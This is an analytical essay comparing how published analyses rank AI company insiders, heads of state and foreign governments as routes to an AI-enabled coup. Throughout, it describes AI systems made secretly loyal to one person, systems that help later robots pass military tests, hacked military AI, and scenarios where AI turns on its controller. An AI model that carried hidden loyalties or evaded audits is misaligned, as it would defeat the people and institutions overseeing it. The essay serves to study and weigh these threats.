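# AI Company Insiders, States and Foreign Powers: How Published Analyses Rank the Routes to an AI-Enabled Seizure of Power

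## What the analyses compare

Several researchers, and the chief executive of one AI company, have argued in print that advanced artificial intelligence could let a very small group take control of a country, perhaps permanently. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group that relies on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. These writers largely agree on how this could happen, but they disagree about whether to worry most about the people who run AI companies, the politicians and generals who already run states, or foreign governments.

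How the routes rank affects how people should respond to them. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a seizure by company leaders harder and a seizure by government officials easier. Whether someone accepts that trade-off probably depends on whether they worry more about company leaders or presidents.

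### Three routes

A frontier AI developer is a company or government project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Its insiders are the people with authority or privileged access inside it, above all the chief executive and senior staff. The insider route is a seizure of power by these people. For example, suppose one company is far ahead of its rivals and its AI systems design most of the army's weapons. The chief executive secretly makes those systems loyal to himself, and when the government moves to break up the company, the generals discover that he controls their weapons.

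In the state-led route, the actor is a country's own head of state, government or military. A president might replace police and civil servants with AI systems that put presidential orders first, use those systems to watch and prosecute opponents, and then dissolve the legislature. The term also covers rulers who already hold unchecked power and use AI so that nobody can remove them, even though power doesn't change hands in that case.

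In the foreign route, one country's government uses AI to dominate or subvert another country. A government with far better AI could use superior drones to defeat a neighbour, or secretly tamper with the AI that the neighbour's army relies on.

The routes overlap. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tell a short fictional story in which the US government puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project, and he turns its systems against the president. Reeves is a public official, but he counts as an insider because his power comes from his place inside the developer. If the president had used the same systems to disband Congress, the case would be state-led. One route can also lead to another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that very rapid AI progress might let one country dominate all the others, so a company executive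 or president who seized power there could end up ruling foreigners as well.

### Sudden coups and slow ones

In a military coup, senior officers send troops to take key buildings and announce over the radio that they are in charge. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a conversation with Filan, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why this can work even when few soldiers take part. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so the plotters mainly have to convince the rest of the army that the outcome is settled. 80,000 Hours cites an example from the coup scholar Erica De Bruin, in which sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, though armies in mature democracies have rarely even attempted one.

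In an executive coup, which scholars also call a self-coup or *autogolpe*, someone already in office removes the legal limits on their own power. This usually happens through autocratisation, in which officeholders remove checks and balances step by step. They put loyalists on the courts and in the legislature, and they pass laws that move authority to the executive. Davidson's example of the whole process is Venezuela. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it was a fairly healthy, 40-year-old democracy before Hugo Chávez came to power and had almost no working checks 10 or 20 years later.

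Hadshar concedes that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is blurry and political. Venezuela's coup is hard to date, for example, and a government can backslide partway and then stop. Both kinds of coup are state-led. A company's insiders fit neither, since they hold no public office and command no troops. Davidson looks to the history of new military technologies for precedents for plotters who build their own force.

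### What AI would change

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to shoot, officials to carry out orders and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that met so much discontent across society that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers would let a ruler replace the people who refuse.

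Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from the same premise in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are things many humans won't do to other humans. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), extend the point from states to companies. A head of state depends on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might mount a challenge. A company head depends in much the same way on a board and senior executives, and AI could weaken both groups.

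Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three conditions that would make a coup easier. Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above laws and institutions. Secret loyalty is a system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. The three authors have in mind much better AI than existed when they wrote in April 2025, with systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They don't think a coup would require a fully automated army, because small forces have won before.

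Davidson and his co-authors argue that militaries might field machines that obey illegal orders. They grant that militaries will be cautious and that developers will face pressure to make AI systems follow the law. But leaders can use their authority to push for systems that answer to them, it is hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, and a war scare could rush the decision. The argument rests on plausibility, because there is no track record of AI-enabled coups to check it against. The same is true of most of the comparisons in these analyses.

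If AI replaced people who could refuse orders, each actor would benefit differently. A president already has legal command of an army and lacks only soldiers who will obey an unlawful order. The head of an AI company controls the AI but has no army or claim to office. A foreign government may have both soldiers and AI, but it has to get past another state's defences. Much of the disagreement over ranking is about which of these obstacles AI would remove first.

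The analyses also consider the speed of AI progress. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that happens when AI systems do AI research, because better AI does the research faster and so produces better AI sooner. AI already does part of this work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But Hadshar allows that an intelligence explosion may never happen or may fizzle out quickly.

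If AI progress does accelerate sharply, it could widen the capability lead, which is how far one developer's best AI is ahead of everyone else's. For example, a hypothetical developer might be six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI researchers start making a year of ordinary progress each month, that lead becomes equal to six years of ordinary progress, and the rival is badly outmatched for those six months. The size of the lead is therefore a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Another crux is whether governments can overrule AI companies.

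All of this concerns humans who seize power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve some of both. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional scenario written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, Kastner says an outside observer could hardly distinguish a chief executive who uses loyal AI to take power from an AI that exploits the chief executive and later turns on him. The chief executive might not know either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar point about coups that succeed for a while, until the AI systems behind them take over.

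The documents also don't all compare the same outcome. Forethought examines the seizure of a state. Extreme power concentration is a different outcome, in which a very small group makes all the important decisions, whether or not it got there by a coup. A company might reach it by growing so rich that governments no longer matter much. Hadshar notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so even a successful coup in the most powerful country could fall far short of that. Stead and Hobbs use a similar term for a small group disempowering most people, but add the condition that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

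### The documents

Forethought published its report in April 2025. Fenwick (2025) condensed much of it that month in *AI-enabled power grabs*, the first version of an 80,000 Hours profile that Hadshar rewrote in December. The table lists both alongside the later documents.

| Date | Document | Author and type | Actors it names | Does it rank them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Forethought | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar; research report | Leaders of frontier AI developers, heads of state, military officials; foreign adversaries in passing | Lists the first three together as the likeliest, without order; puts company leaders first for secret loyalty only |
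| April 2025 | 80,000 Hours, first version | Fenwick; short problem profile | AI developers, military leaders, political leaders; hostile foreign governments in passing | Lists them without order |
| October 2025 | AI Futures Project | Kastner; fictional scenario with commentary | A company chief executive; as alternatives, a US or Chinese head of state, or a small group | Lists the alternatives without order |
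| December 2025 | 80,000 Hours, second version | Hadshar; longer problem profile | AI company leaders, heads of state, officials, militaries, foreign adversaries | Declines to rank; reports that experts disagree about which dynamics matter most |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Amodei; personal essay | The Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other non-democracies with large datacentres, AI companies | Ranks them by severity, in that order |
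| 2026 | Stead and Hobbs | Stead and Hobbs; conceptual framework | Heads of state, company leaders, whole countries | Lists them without order; sorts by mechanism |

Few of these writers set out to rank the routes, and only Amodei gives an explicit order across states and companies, with states first. Readers have to infer the others' rankings from their reasoning, and can easily get them wrong. Writing at length about one actor doesn't mean the writer thinks that actor is the most likely to seize power. Kastner's whole story, for example, is about a chief executive, but it assumes from the start that he is hungry for power and that his company has a commanding lead, and Kastner warns against relying too heavily on that one case when designing policy. The analyses also use different criteria: Amodei ranks by severity, Forethought writes about who is most likely to stage a coup, and 80,000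 Hours considers how pressing a problem is.

The documents also overlap in who wrote and commented on them. Fenwick acknowledges that the first 80,000 Hours profile rests largely on the Forethought report, and Hadshar, who wrote the second profile, is one of that report's three authors. Kastner thanks Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for their comments and draws heavily on their report. They in turn thank Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar. This overlap is roughly what one would expect in a small field. Hadshar wrote in her December profile that she knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who were working to reduce the risk. Five of the six documents name both company leaders and heads of state, but because of the overlap, their agreement is closer to one line of thought developed by several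 people than to five independent findings.

Amodei has weaker ties to the Forethought report. None of the reviewers he names wrote it, though Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who did, cite his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and borrow his image of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. He also runs one of the companies he is ranking, which he admits is awkward.

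## Forethought: company leaders among the likeliest coup-makers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three groups as the likeliest to stage an AI-enabled coup: leaders of frontier AI developers, heads of state and military officials. Forethought announced their report as a warning about a danger comparable in importance to AI takeover. They explain what would make each group dangerous but don't say which is the likeliest overall, though they clearly put one group first on some narrower questions.

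The Forethought report's list of likely coup-makers mostly identifies people who would have the opportunity to seize power. In a footnote, the report declines to estimate how many leaders would want to. It describes the most plausible coup-maker as someone who starts out wanting much less than a whole country. He might go further out of vanity or ideology, or because he sincerely believes that disaster will follow if he holds back. Davidson described a similar drift to 80,000 Hours, in which someone who already has a fair amount of power keeps trying to double it and realises only very late that he could take everything. Readers who think politicians are more likely to want power than executives, or the reverse, would have to adjust the list without guidance from the report.

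### Singular loyalty

Singular loyalty suits a head of state best. If robots replace soldiers, somebody has to decide whose orders the robots follow, and a US president can reasonably argue that they should follow his, since he is the commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. The robots end up carrying out some illegal orders, even though nobody meant to build an army for a coup.

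Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control over the military, but that the people who wrote it didn't have robot armies in mind. He can't be confident that its wording would prohibit a robot army loyal to the president personally.

Davidson thinks a president wouldn't need especially clever AI for an executive coup. Loyal machines in the army could be enough by themselves, because the strategy is obvious once they are in place. He is much less sure that brilliant AI advisers would be enough without loyal machines. The most obvious move for a president with only the advisers would be to ask them how to get loyal machines deployed.

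Senior officers could also benefit from obedient robots. They command part of the army and have a say in what it buys, though they can't claim, as a president can, to head the whole chain of command.

Company leaders can get singular loyalty most easily inside their own companies. Forethought describes a developer that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity, so it ends up refusing only illegal ones. Forethought sees few obstacles to such automation, because executives have wide latitude over how they run their organisations. Although an obedient research department can't seize a government by force, it gives an executive control over what the next AI systems are like.

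### Secret loyalty

The authors think an executive at a leading AI developer is the person most likely to make an AI system secretly loyal. Doing so requires influence over how developers build the system. At present it would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. The authors also judged in 2025 that researchers had managed to train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI systems.

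Forethought expects this to change once AI does most of the research. A chief executive could then order obedient AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and there might be no humans around to object. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might control weapons years later. An army could test its new robots carefully and still be too late, because the systems that designed them would already have been disloyal and could have worked hard on getting the robots past the tests.

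Davidson told Filan that he doesn't normally picture secret loyalties in an executive coup, because a head of state has enough political power to simply claim that AI systems should be loyal to him.

Forethought also considers other possible coup-makers, including government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Officials become more plausible as the state takes control of AI development, because some of them would then effectively be AI executives. Among employees, Davidson thinks the people who shape a model's personality and goals are better placed than those who test it, though he admits he doesn't know much about how the companies organise these teams.

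The threat from company leaders depends heavily on whether auditors could find a secret loyalty in an AI system. The authors concede that detection will improve as AI does. Auditors could test a system in a very wide range of situations, study its internal activity or inspect its training data. The authors worry mainly that auditors will have weaker AI than the company, or that the company won't give them enough access. A second developer of similar ability would therefore help a great deal, because each developer's AI could audit the other's and one person is unlikely to have corrupted both. A president who argues for openly loyal robots doesn't need to outwit auditors, so a second developer would do less to stop him.

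### Exclusive access

Exclusive access to the best AI systems favours company leaders at first. Davidson told Filan that an AI company has it by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene quite heavily in AI development to get it. Forethought expects fewer developers to stay at the frontier as costs rise, progress speeds up and governments perhaps merge projects. It also expects fewer people within each developer to be able to use the best systems.

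Access to powerful models would narrow inside a company partly for good reasons. A system that can design weapons or break into computer networks is too dangerous to release, and a cautious company might keep it from most of its own staff. But the chief executive could insist on using it without restrictions or monitoring, perhaps saying that this makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. Researchers currently need powerful models to do their jobs, but they wouldn't once AI did those jobs for them.

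Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a developer could use the computers that trained a superhuman system to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power, he said, would have the equivalent of at least a million talented people working on how to seize power.

Outsiders might not know the capability exists. When the Forethought report came out, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. Company leaders can exploit this secrecy more easily than a president can, because a president has to know a system exists before asking for it.

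The companies' head start might be brief, because a head of state who learns about their AI may well get access to it. The authors think heads of state and military leaders could demand access on national security grounds, and that employees would struggle to stop them. Davidson adds that if there are several companies, each would be in a weak position to refuse a government that wanted AI without guardrails.

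The conditions also reinforce each other. A chief executive could use openly loyal AI researchers to create secretly loyal AI, and eventually control an army he has no right to command. A president who already commands the army could use exclusive access to AI advisers to find out whether its robots would follow him in a coup. Forethought thinks this information would be valuable because it expects militaries to field robots that nobody trained with coups in mind. Nobody could be sure how those robots would react to a coup, so a plotter who could find out would take a much smaller risk.

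### Paths to a coup

Forethought's report describes several ways these advantages could lead to a coup. A plotter might turn the state's own military AI against it or build a new armed force. A plotter might also use AI to help carry out an ordinary coup or erode democracy in the familiar way. The table shows who seems best placed for each. Entries marked "report" appear in the report itself, while those marked "inference" follow from its reasoning but aren't stated there.

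| Path | Best-placed actor | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure in military AI | Head of state or senior military official | Report | Has the authority to press for systems that obey him |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Leader of a frontier AI developer | Report | Controls the AI that designs later systems |
| Hacking of military AI | Leader of a frontier AI developer, unless the government has taken over the best AI | Inference | The authors say only that the attacker needs far better cyber capabilities than anyone else |
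| Rapid build-up of a personal guard | Head of state or senior military official | Report | Can abuse military procurement |
| Rapid build-up from an industrial base | Leader of a developer with a near-monopoly | Report | Owns the factories and robots |
| AI-assisted military coup | Senior military officers | Inference | The authors' example features officers with access to the best cyber tools |
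| AI-assisted backsliding | Head of state | Report | Already holds the office whose limits he removes |

Hacking is the hardest path to assign to one type of actor. In the Forethought scenario, a government has centralised AI development, and the president and a few officials keep the best cyber capabilities for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's robots and imposes martial law. Although he is commander-in-chief, he would need to hack the robots if they followed the law rather than his orders. Without centralisation, a company's leaders would probably have those capabilities first.

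Building a new force is the only use of military AI on the list that could work if the army had adopted none. It is also where Forethought comes closest to ranking a company leader's options. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates most kinds of work, raises trillions of dollars and fills the country with factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive switches the factories to making weapons. The chief executive could instead build a secret army from the outset, but Forethought considers that riskier and less plausible. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the company might not need to produce any weapons, because the threat that it could do so might be enough.

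The older kinds of coup would become easier, partly because AI could destabilise a country by causing job losses and international tension. Forethought also compares AI with oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might also become less accountable. Cheap AI labour would also let officials use legal powers that they lack the staff to exercise. These changes would mostly help whoever is already in office.

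Counting the rows doesn't show who is most likely to seize power, because the authors don't say that the paths are equally likely, and they left some out. In one omitted path, a company with a lasting monopoly grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns nearly everything and effectively becomes the government, perhaps without breaking the law. The authors considered this path but make no claim about how plausible it is.

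### Project Prometheus

The story of Dr Nathan Reeves and his national AI effort, Project Prometheus, is set in 2030 and combines all three conditions. Once Reeves has an AI system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which meets the condition of singular loyalty. He also has an AI adviser that nobody else can use.

As superintelligence approaches, Reeves begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. His adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the hidden loyalty. The military is soon using drones, tanks and communication networks that Reeves effectively controls. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself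 head of state, promising "a more rational governance structure".

Reeves is an insider on the government's payroll, so he doesn't fit neatly into the paper's list of likely coup-makers. The state has eliminated his competitors and given him the country's computing power, which removes two obstacles that a company chief executive would face.

Forethought's hacking scenario also begins with a government that centralises AI development, but in this one the president keeps the best capabilities for himself and the coup is state-led. Who would stage a coup therefore depends less on whether AI development is public or private than on who can use the best systems and who can change them. A government that nationalised AI because it feared company executives might still end up with someone like Reeves, or with a president who could seize power without such a person. Forethought advises governments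 to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to design any such project so that nobody can use it for a coup.

### Davidson's three threat models

When Davidson talked to 80,000 Hours, he sorted the possible seizures of power by method, listing military coups, autocratisation and self-built hard power, in which a plotter creates his own armed forces and economic strength.

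The term "military coup" is slightly misleading when AI is involved, because no soldier has to take part. A president could carry one out with robots that obey him, and so could an executive whose company had made the robots secretly loyal to him.

Autocratisation is a route open to politicians, but Davidson finds it hard to see how it could quickly give anyone absolute power in the United States. Changing the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the approval of most state legislatures, and senators serve six-year terms. He suggests that an impatient president might instead rush AI into the army with careless safeguards, then stage a military coup.

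The natural route for a company is to build its own hard power, but this route has the weakest historical support. Davidson's precedents are the longbow at Agincourt, British industry and the nuclear bomb, all of which helped one country defeat others. He knows of no private group that developed a new technology and used it to take over a country. But he argues that if AI goes from useless to superhuman at weapons research within a couple of years, a company might get ahead of its own government before anyone reacts.

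An executive who had planted secret loyalties early could benefit from any of these routes. The AI systems that run the army might be loyal to him, and so might the robots in other companies' factories. The AI assistants that politicians and voters consult could nudge them towards opinions that suit him, although Davidson doubts that AI will have unlimited powers of persuasion.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a political faction allied with the leading AI company would have the best chance of seizing power, and Davidson agreed. The politicians would bring legitimacy, and the company would bring money and AI to do the planning. A friendly president could also decline to enforce the law against a company building up a private force. If Wiblin and Davidson are right, comparing presidents with chief executives leaves out the most dangerous case, an alliance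 between the two.

### Company or president?

Davidson compared company leaders and presidents most directly in his conversation with Filan. Presidents have the stronger historical precedent, since elected leaders have ended democracies such as Venezuela's. Davidson's main example of a corporate coup is the fruit company that arranged a military takeover in a poor country, the original "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. Such a firm has no soldiers and would have to conspire with rival suppliers. AI could remove both obstacles if machines replaced soldiers and one developer's systems designed most of the weapons.

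Davidson then weighed the company's easy access to AI against its need for secrecy. An executive who creates a secret loyalty has to worry for years that it will be discovered. Somebody could invent a better test and try it on an old copy of the model, or an employee could look through the training records. Davidson expected that superintelligent AI would eventually find a way around this, but for most of an intelligence explosion, the executive might conclude from his analysis that he was likely to get caught. A president, by contrast, would act openly and claim a legitimate reason at every step. Davidson concluded that there were "things on both sides of the ledger".

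Later in the conversation, Davidson said the company would face another problem, because he doesn't expect one general-purpose AI model to control every drone and robot. A real automated army would contain hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and the plotter's AI would have to give him control of all of it. Military contractors might spot flaws in the designs, and the armed forces already worry about foreign spies inside AI companies. Davidson thinks gaining that control might be impossible.

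Filan also suggested that an executive who has just taught an AI system to hide its loyalties ought to wonder whether it is hiding something from him too, and that this might deter him. Davidson doubted this would stop many people, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders do and be confident enough to deploy its AI widely anyway. But he accepted that an executive already worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to rush it into the army.

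These remarks make a coup by the head of state seem more likely, relative to one by company leaders, than the report does. A government might be able to take away a company's exclusive access, and the company can't easily avoid the need for secrecy. But Davidson doesn't draw that conclusion himself, and he didn't divide the rough probability of a US coup he gave Filan between companies and presidents.

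Davidson is more definite about other countries. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup in the long run, because their leaders have already taken half or more of the steps. He grants that in China this might look more like cementing the existing system than a coup. He doesn't mention company executives as a danger there.

The Forethought report recommends safeguards against both. Developers would have security that works even against their own senior executives. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. If a developer didn't release an AI system that was very good at political strategy, it would give trusted outsiders the same access to it that its executives and the head of state have.

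### Foreign governments

The Forethought report treats foreign governments as a possible source of secret loyalties, though a less likely one than company leaders, and leaves them off its list of the most likely coup-makers. Forethought expects major powers to have some agents inside each other's leading AI developers, and thinks a few agents could accomplish a lot with a large hacking and research effort behind them. Even then, the foreign government would be relying on people inside the developer.

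Foreign rivals more often help domestic plotters unintentionally. A government that fears foreign rivals has reasons to rush robots into the army and merge its AI projects. In one scenario, a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power so that he can claim emergency powers.

Davidson doesn't expect other countries to reverse a coup in the United States either. He told 80,000 Hours that they rarely manage this even in weak states without nuclear weapons, and that it would be far harder in the United States. But he welcomes British plans to build more computing capacity as a safeguard against an American dictator.

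Davidson thinks foreign domination is more likely to come after a domestic coup, because someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the United States first. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison with Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. British output therefore grew nearly ninefold relative to everyone else's. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, and the same relative growth would raise its share to roughly three-quarters.

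Davidson told Filan that a democratic United States probably wouldn't use such a lead to dominate everyone else. Many of its powerful groups value trade and view other countries favorably. Its AI companies would also compete for foreign customers, which would keep prices down. A dictator could order all of them to charge an extortionate price, and countries with no other source of powerful AI would have to pay it.

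## Dario Amodei and others: states before companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that are competitive in AI, and then about non-democratic countries that host large datacentres. He ranks AI companies fourth, calling them "the next tier of risk".

Amodei writes that he is worried about these actors "in order of severity", which is ambiguous. It could mean that a Chinese AI dictatorship would do the most harm, or that China worries him most, in which case likelihood matters too. He warns early in the essay that nothing in it is meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood. But he also says the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, which sounds like a claim about likelihood. The order is best read as a ranking of his overall concern, although he names severity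 as the measure.

### The criteria

Amodei argues, as a general principle, that anyone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so the actors to watch are the most powerful ones and those closest to AI. Terrorism is different, because even a weak attacker can do enormous damage where attack is much easier than defence. The principle alone doesn't determine whether states or companies rank first, since "most powerful" suggests governments and "closest to AI" suggests companies.

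He then gives three criteria: access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression. He joins them with "or" and doesn't weight them. He also doesn't score each actor, but his descriptions can be arranged in a table.

| Actor, in Amodei's order | Access to AI | Political power | Record of repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States, and likeliest to overtake it | Runs an autocratic state | Already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs |
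| Democracies competitive in AI | Includes the leader, the United States | Armies and intelligence agencies, under legal limits | Safeguards normally hold, but some are eroding |
| Non-democracies with large datacentres | Could run frontier models but not improve on them | Control a state | Mostly less repressive than China |
| AI companies | Train the best models and know most about using them | Lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure | None mentioned |

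Companies do very well on access, so they can come last only if the other two criteria count for more. The third group has weaker access, since a government that hosts a foreign company's datacentre would have to seize it first and could then use only the models it was able to run there. Amodei calls this "a risk to keep in mind" and adds in a footnote that such datacentres pose little danger unless they are very large. His language about companies is, if anything, stronger, since he says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. The gap between third and fourth place therefore looks small, and he may well have given it little thought.

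### Why a state's power counts for so much

Amodei names four tools of AI-enabled autocracy: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". A government can acquire most of these openly, because armies buy weapons and police conduct surveillance as part of their normal work. If a company started building a drone army or a national surveillance system, much of that work would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

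Existing law might not stop a government from using AI to monitor its citizens. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record street-corner conversations across the country. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

An autocracy also has fewer steps to take than a chief executive, who would have to take over a state first. China's rulers already hold power, so they don't have to plot or win over an army, and AI would mainly help them make sure nobody could ever remove them. Amodei says this may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies to which it exports surveillance technology.

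Amodei ranks democracies second because their protections depend partly on the large number of people needed to run an army or an intelligence agency. US protections include the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the army's role in domestic policing. AI tools need so few operators that a handful of officials might get around these laws and the norms that support them. Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but he compares democracies to an immune system, which sometimes attacks the body it protects.

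Governments may also be able to take a company's AI by law or by force, while companies have no comparable power over governments. Together, these points make a strong case for ranking states ahead of companies, at least while states keep their current advantages.

The case for ranking China first concerns AI-enabled autocracy, a much wider category than coups. It includes a regime that uses AI to tighten control over its own population, even if power never changes hands. Forethought asks who might seize a state, and counts company leaders among the most likely candidates. The two assessments are compatible, because the Chinese government could be the gravest threat to freedom even if an American executive were more likely to attempt a coup.

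### What companies have and lack

In Amodei's account, companies' strengths are their datacentres, models, expertise and influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users. The only way he spells out for them to gain power is by using their products to brainwash those users.

Amodei doesn't discuss secret loyalties when he ranks companies, and this omission is probably the biggest weakness in the case for putting them last. An executive who planted secret loyalties in the state's own systems would be using the infrastructure that Amodei says companies lack. The executive would still lack legitimacy, but most people who stage coups also lack it.

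Amodei's proposed safeguards are more relevant to this danger. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, and not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The second promise would make it harder for an executive to get exclusive access to the best AI. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate, since its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

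Amodei gave companies more weight in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He points out that companies have sometimes captured a state or come to resemble one, citing the American Gilded Age and Britain's East India Company. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both. He doesn't rank the two in that essay.

The East India Company is a better precedent for the insider route than an ordinary arms manufacturer, because it had its own army and ruled much of India. But it held a royal charter, and the British Crown took over its powers in 1858, so the example also supports ranking states above companies.

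### Domination from abroad

Amodei gives foreign governments much more weight than Forethought does. He asks readers to imagine that one country's military controls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Without comparable AI, he writes, other countries would be like mice at war with humans.

In June Amodei illustrated this in more detail. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on weapons research, and still have 70 million left. He thinks a country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. These comparisons illustrate the claim but aren't evidence for it.

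Amodei thinks nuclear weapons may still deter a country with better AI from trying to conquer others, but that too much is at stake to rely on this. He suggests that AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also use surveillance and propaganda, so that its victim never had a clear moment to threaten retaliation. Or it might invade with drones, betting that the victim would hesitate to start a nuclear war in response.

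A country could also try to defend itself with its own drones and cyberdefences. Amodei thinks these would work only if the defender's AI was about as good as the attacker's, so security would depend on a balance of power in AI. An intelligence explosion could upset that balance by putting the leading country too far ahead for others to catch up.

Even a stable balance of power would protect countries only from each other. Amodei fears a world like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where rival blocs can't conquer one another but their governments repress their own people.

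His main remedy is to stop selling China chips and the machines that make them. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in its policy paper *2028* (2026), which argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. The paper cites a forecast, highlighted in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, that the total computing capacity of Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through datacentres abroad.

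These figures weaken part of the case for ranking China first. To dominate the United States with AI, China would probably have to overtake it, but China is forecast to fall further behind in hardware. What China's government could do to people it already rules is therefore a stronger reason for ranking it first than what it could do to other countries.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Amodei would presumably answer that sufficiently powerful AI would improve most of these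 too. Bauschard asks in reply why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all other factors, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

### Disputes over the order

The political commentator Dave Karpf has most directly attacked Amodei's position as a chief executive who assesses his own industry, though he was responding to a later essay about slowing AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

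The ranking suits Anthropic in some ways. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and the need to arm democracies justifies its work for American defence and intelligence agencies. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a hostile review of the January essay, points out that an arms race would be very profitable for the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get regulations passed. That accusation, if true, would cast doubt on every risk in the ranking as well as their order.

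In Amodei's defence, he could have left companies off the list, and he asks the public to watch them closely. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Companies lack the legal authority and armed forces of a state, though they might not need them to seize power once AI is much more capable.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* questions Amodei's ranking. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, notes that companies come only fourth and comments, "Curious." If humans keep control of AI, he expects the advantage to go to whoever has the most AI geniuses willing to cooperate, combined with whoever has capital. This makes access to AI the main criterion, which would move the leading companies well up the list. He also suspects that Amodei is severely limited in what he can say publicly.

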